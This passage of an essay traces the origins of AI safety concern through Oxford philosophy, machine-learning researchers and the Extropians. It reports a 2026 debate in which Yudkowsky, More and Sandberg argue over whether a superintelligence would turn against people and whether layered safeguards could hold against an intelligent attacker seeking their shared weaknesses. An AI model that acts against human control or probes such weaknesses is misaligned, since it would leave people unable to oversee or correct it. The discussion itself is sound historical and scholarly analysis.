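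They do not entirely remove the link with eugenics. In 1939 Haldane and Huxley signed a statement on how to improve the world's population genetically. It rejected racial prejudice and argued that nobody could compare people's inborn abilities fairly until they had roughly equal living conditions. Gebru and Torres can point to the statement's eugenic aim, and Hughes to its egalitarian argument. Either way, these earlier writers are better evidence about the ancestry of transhumanism than about that of AI safety, whose researchers seldom cite them as the reason for their concern.

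Oxford moral philosophy had a clearer influence. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, because the survivors of the first, 80 million people at today's population, could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit reached his view without any theory of AI, four years before the first issue of *Extropy*. Toby Ord, whose doctorate Parfit supervised, later estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten, a hundred times his figure for climate change.

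Academic machine learning was another route into AI safety. Spoken Goods' *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*, a summary of an interview with Yoshua Bengio, reports that Bengio had avoided thinking about the dangers of AI because he wanted to feel good about his research. He changed his mind out of love for his children, and now thinks that even a 1 percent chance of human extinction or a worldwide dictatorship would be unacceptable.

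| Researcher | How they came to AI safety | Contact with the older network |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Academic AI. His 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig asked what would happen if the field succeeded | A later edition discussed Yudkowsky's work |
| Toby Ord | Moral philosophy at Oxford | Worked at Bostrom's institute |
| Amanda Askell | Moral philosophy at Oxford and New York University, then OpenAI and Anthropic | Took part in effective altruism from its early years |
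| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks. By 2023 he expected superhuman AI much sooner than before | Signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Neural networks. He became alarmed after the release of ChatGPT | Signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in 2023 |

None of these five needed the Extropians to notice the danger, and Russell had raised the question before Yudkowsky published anything on AI. But all of them eventually had some contact with people or organisations from the older network, which supplied the letters to sign, many of the grants and much of the vocabulary. The best explanation is that several traditions came together, and that the Extropians and rationalists did more than anyone else to turn a scattered worry into a movement.

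### The debate of 9 January 2026

More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky were all regulars on the Extropians list, so their meeting is a useful test of how much a shared origin can explain. In *AI and Human Change*, her invitation to the meeting, Vita-More (2025) called them "four longtime friends with different views".

Their common background is obvious in what they did not need to argue about. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording, everyone took superintelligence seriously. Sandberg proposed copying human brains into software as a slower path to it. Yudkowsky was fairly receptive, and imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" copies cautiously improving one of them. He has more hope for enhanced humans than for AI because many humans start out friendly, and people can tell whether making someone smarter has worked. He had also put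 human enhancement ahead of AI in 1996, so he has kept part of his old Extropian outlook despite his change of mind.

He also repeated what he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. The joke has a serious point about technology, but it is also a small example of the preoccupation with IQ that Gebru and Torres describe.

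Yudkowsky and More disagreed about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought any "black box", a system whose workings its makers don't understand, would end in disaster. More asked why many AIs with different training should all turn against people. He thought AIs with several goals might compromise or settle for a good enough result. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to people, would treat them no better than a machine with one. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many different things but still won't give a stranger a billion dollars.

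Sandberg preferred several layers of imperfect protection, which safety engineers compare to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If five independent layers each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in 100,000 gets through all of them. But about ten in a million attacks would still succeed, and an intelligent attacker would look for weaknesses that all the layers share. Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail but thought they might still be good enough, whereas Yudkowsky thinks there could be no recovering from even one failure.

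Yudkowsky and the others disagreed about both facts and values, though he told them that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". Some of the factual differences can be checked. For example, More said that language models had not done anything truly novel, which was no longer true by the end of the year. As for values, More feared that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI, and he regarded such a regime as an existential threat in itself. Vita-More wanted people to give some weight to the preferences of machines. Someone could also accept all of Yudkowsky's predictions about a treaty and still think that it gave governments too much power.

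The list can explain why these four people had the same concepts, knew one another's arguments and could disagree so bluntly without falling out, but not why they disagree, because all four were on it. Vita-More also chose the speakers for their different views, so the debate isn't evidence of how former Extropians divide as a group.

Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* describes a four-hour discussion between Yudkowsky and Mark Miller, who had designed market-based computing with Drexler and helped write the Foresight guidelines. The two have similar long-term goals. Miller argued that a ban would make a single superintelligence more likely to end up in control of everything, which he sees as the greatest danger. He and More both kept the old distrust of central power and oppose Yudkowsky's treaty. Their politics may have led them to doubt the case for a treaty, or they may have kept their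 politics because they never found that case convincing.
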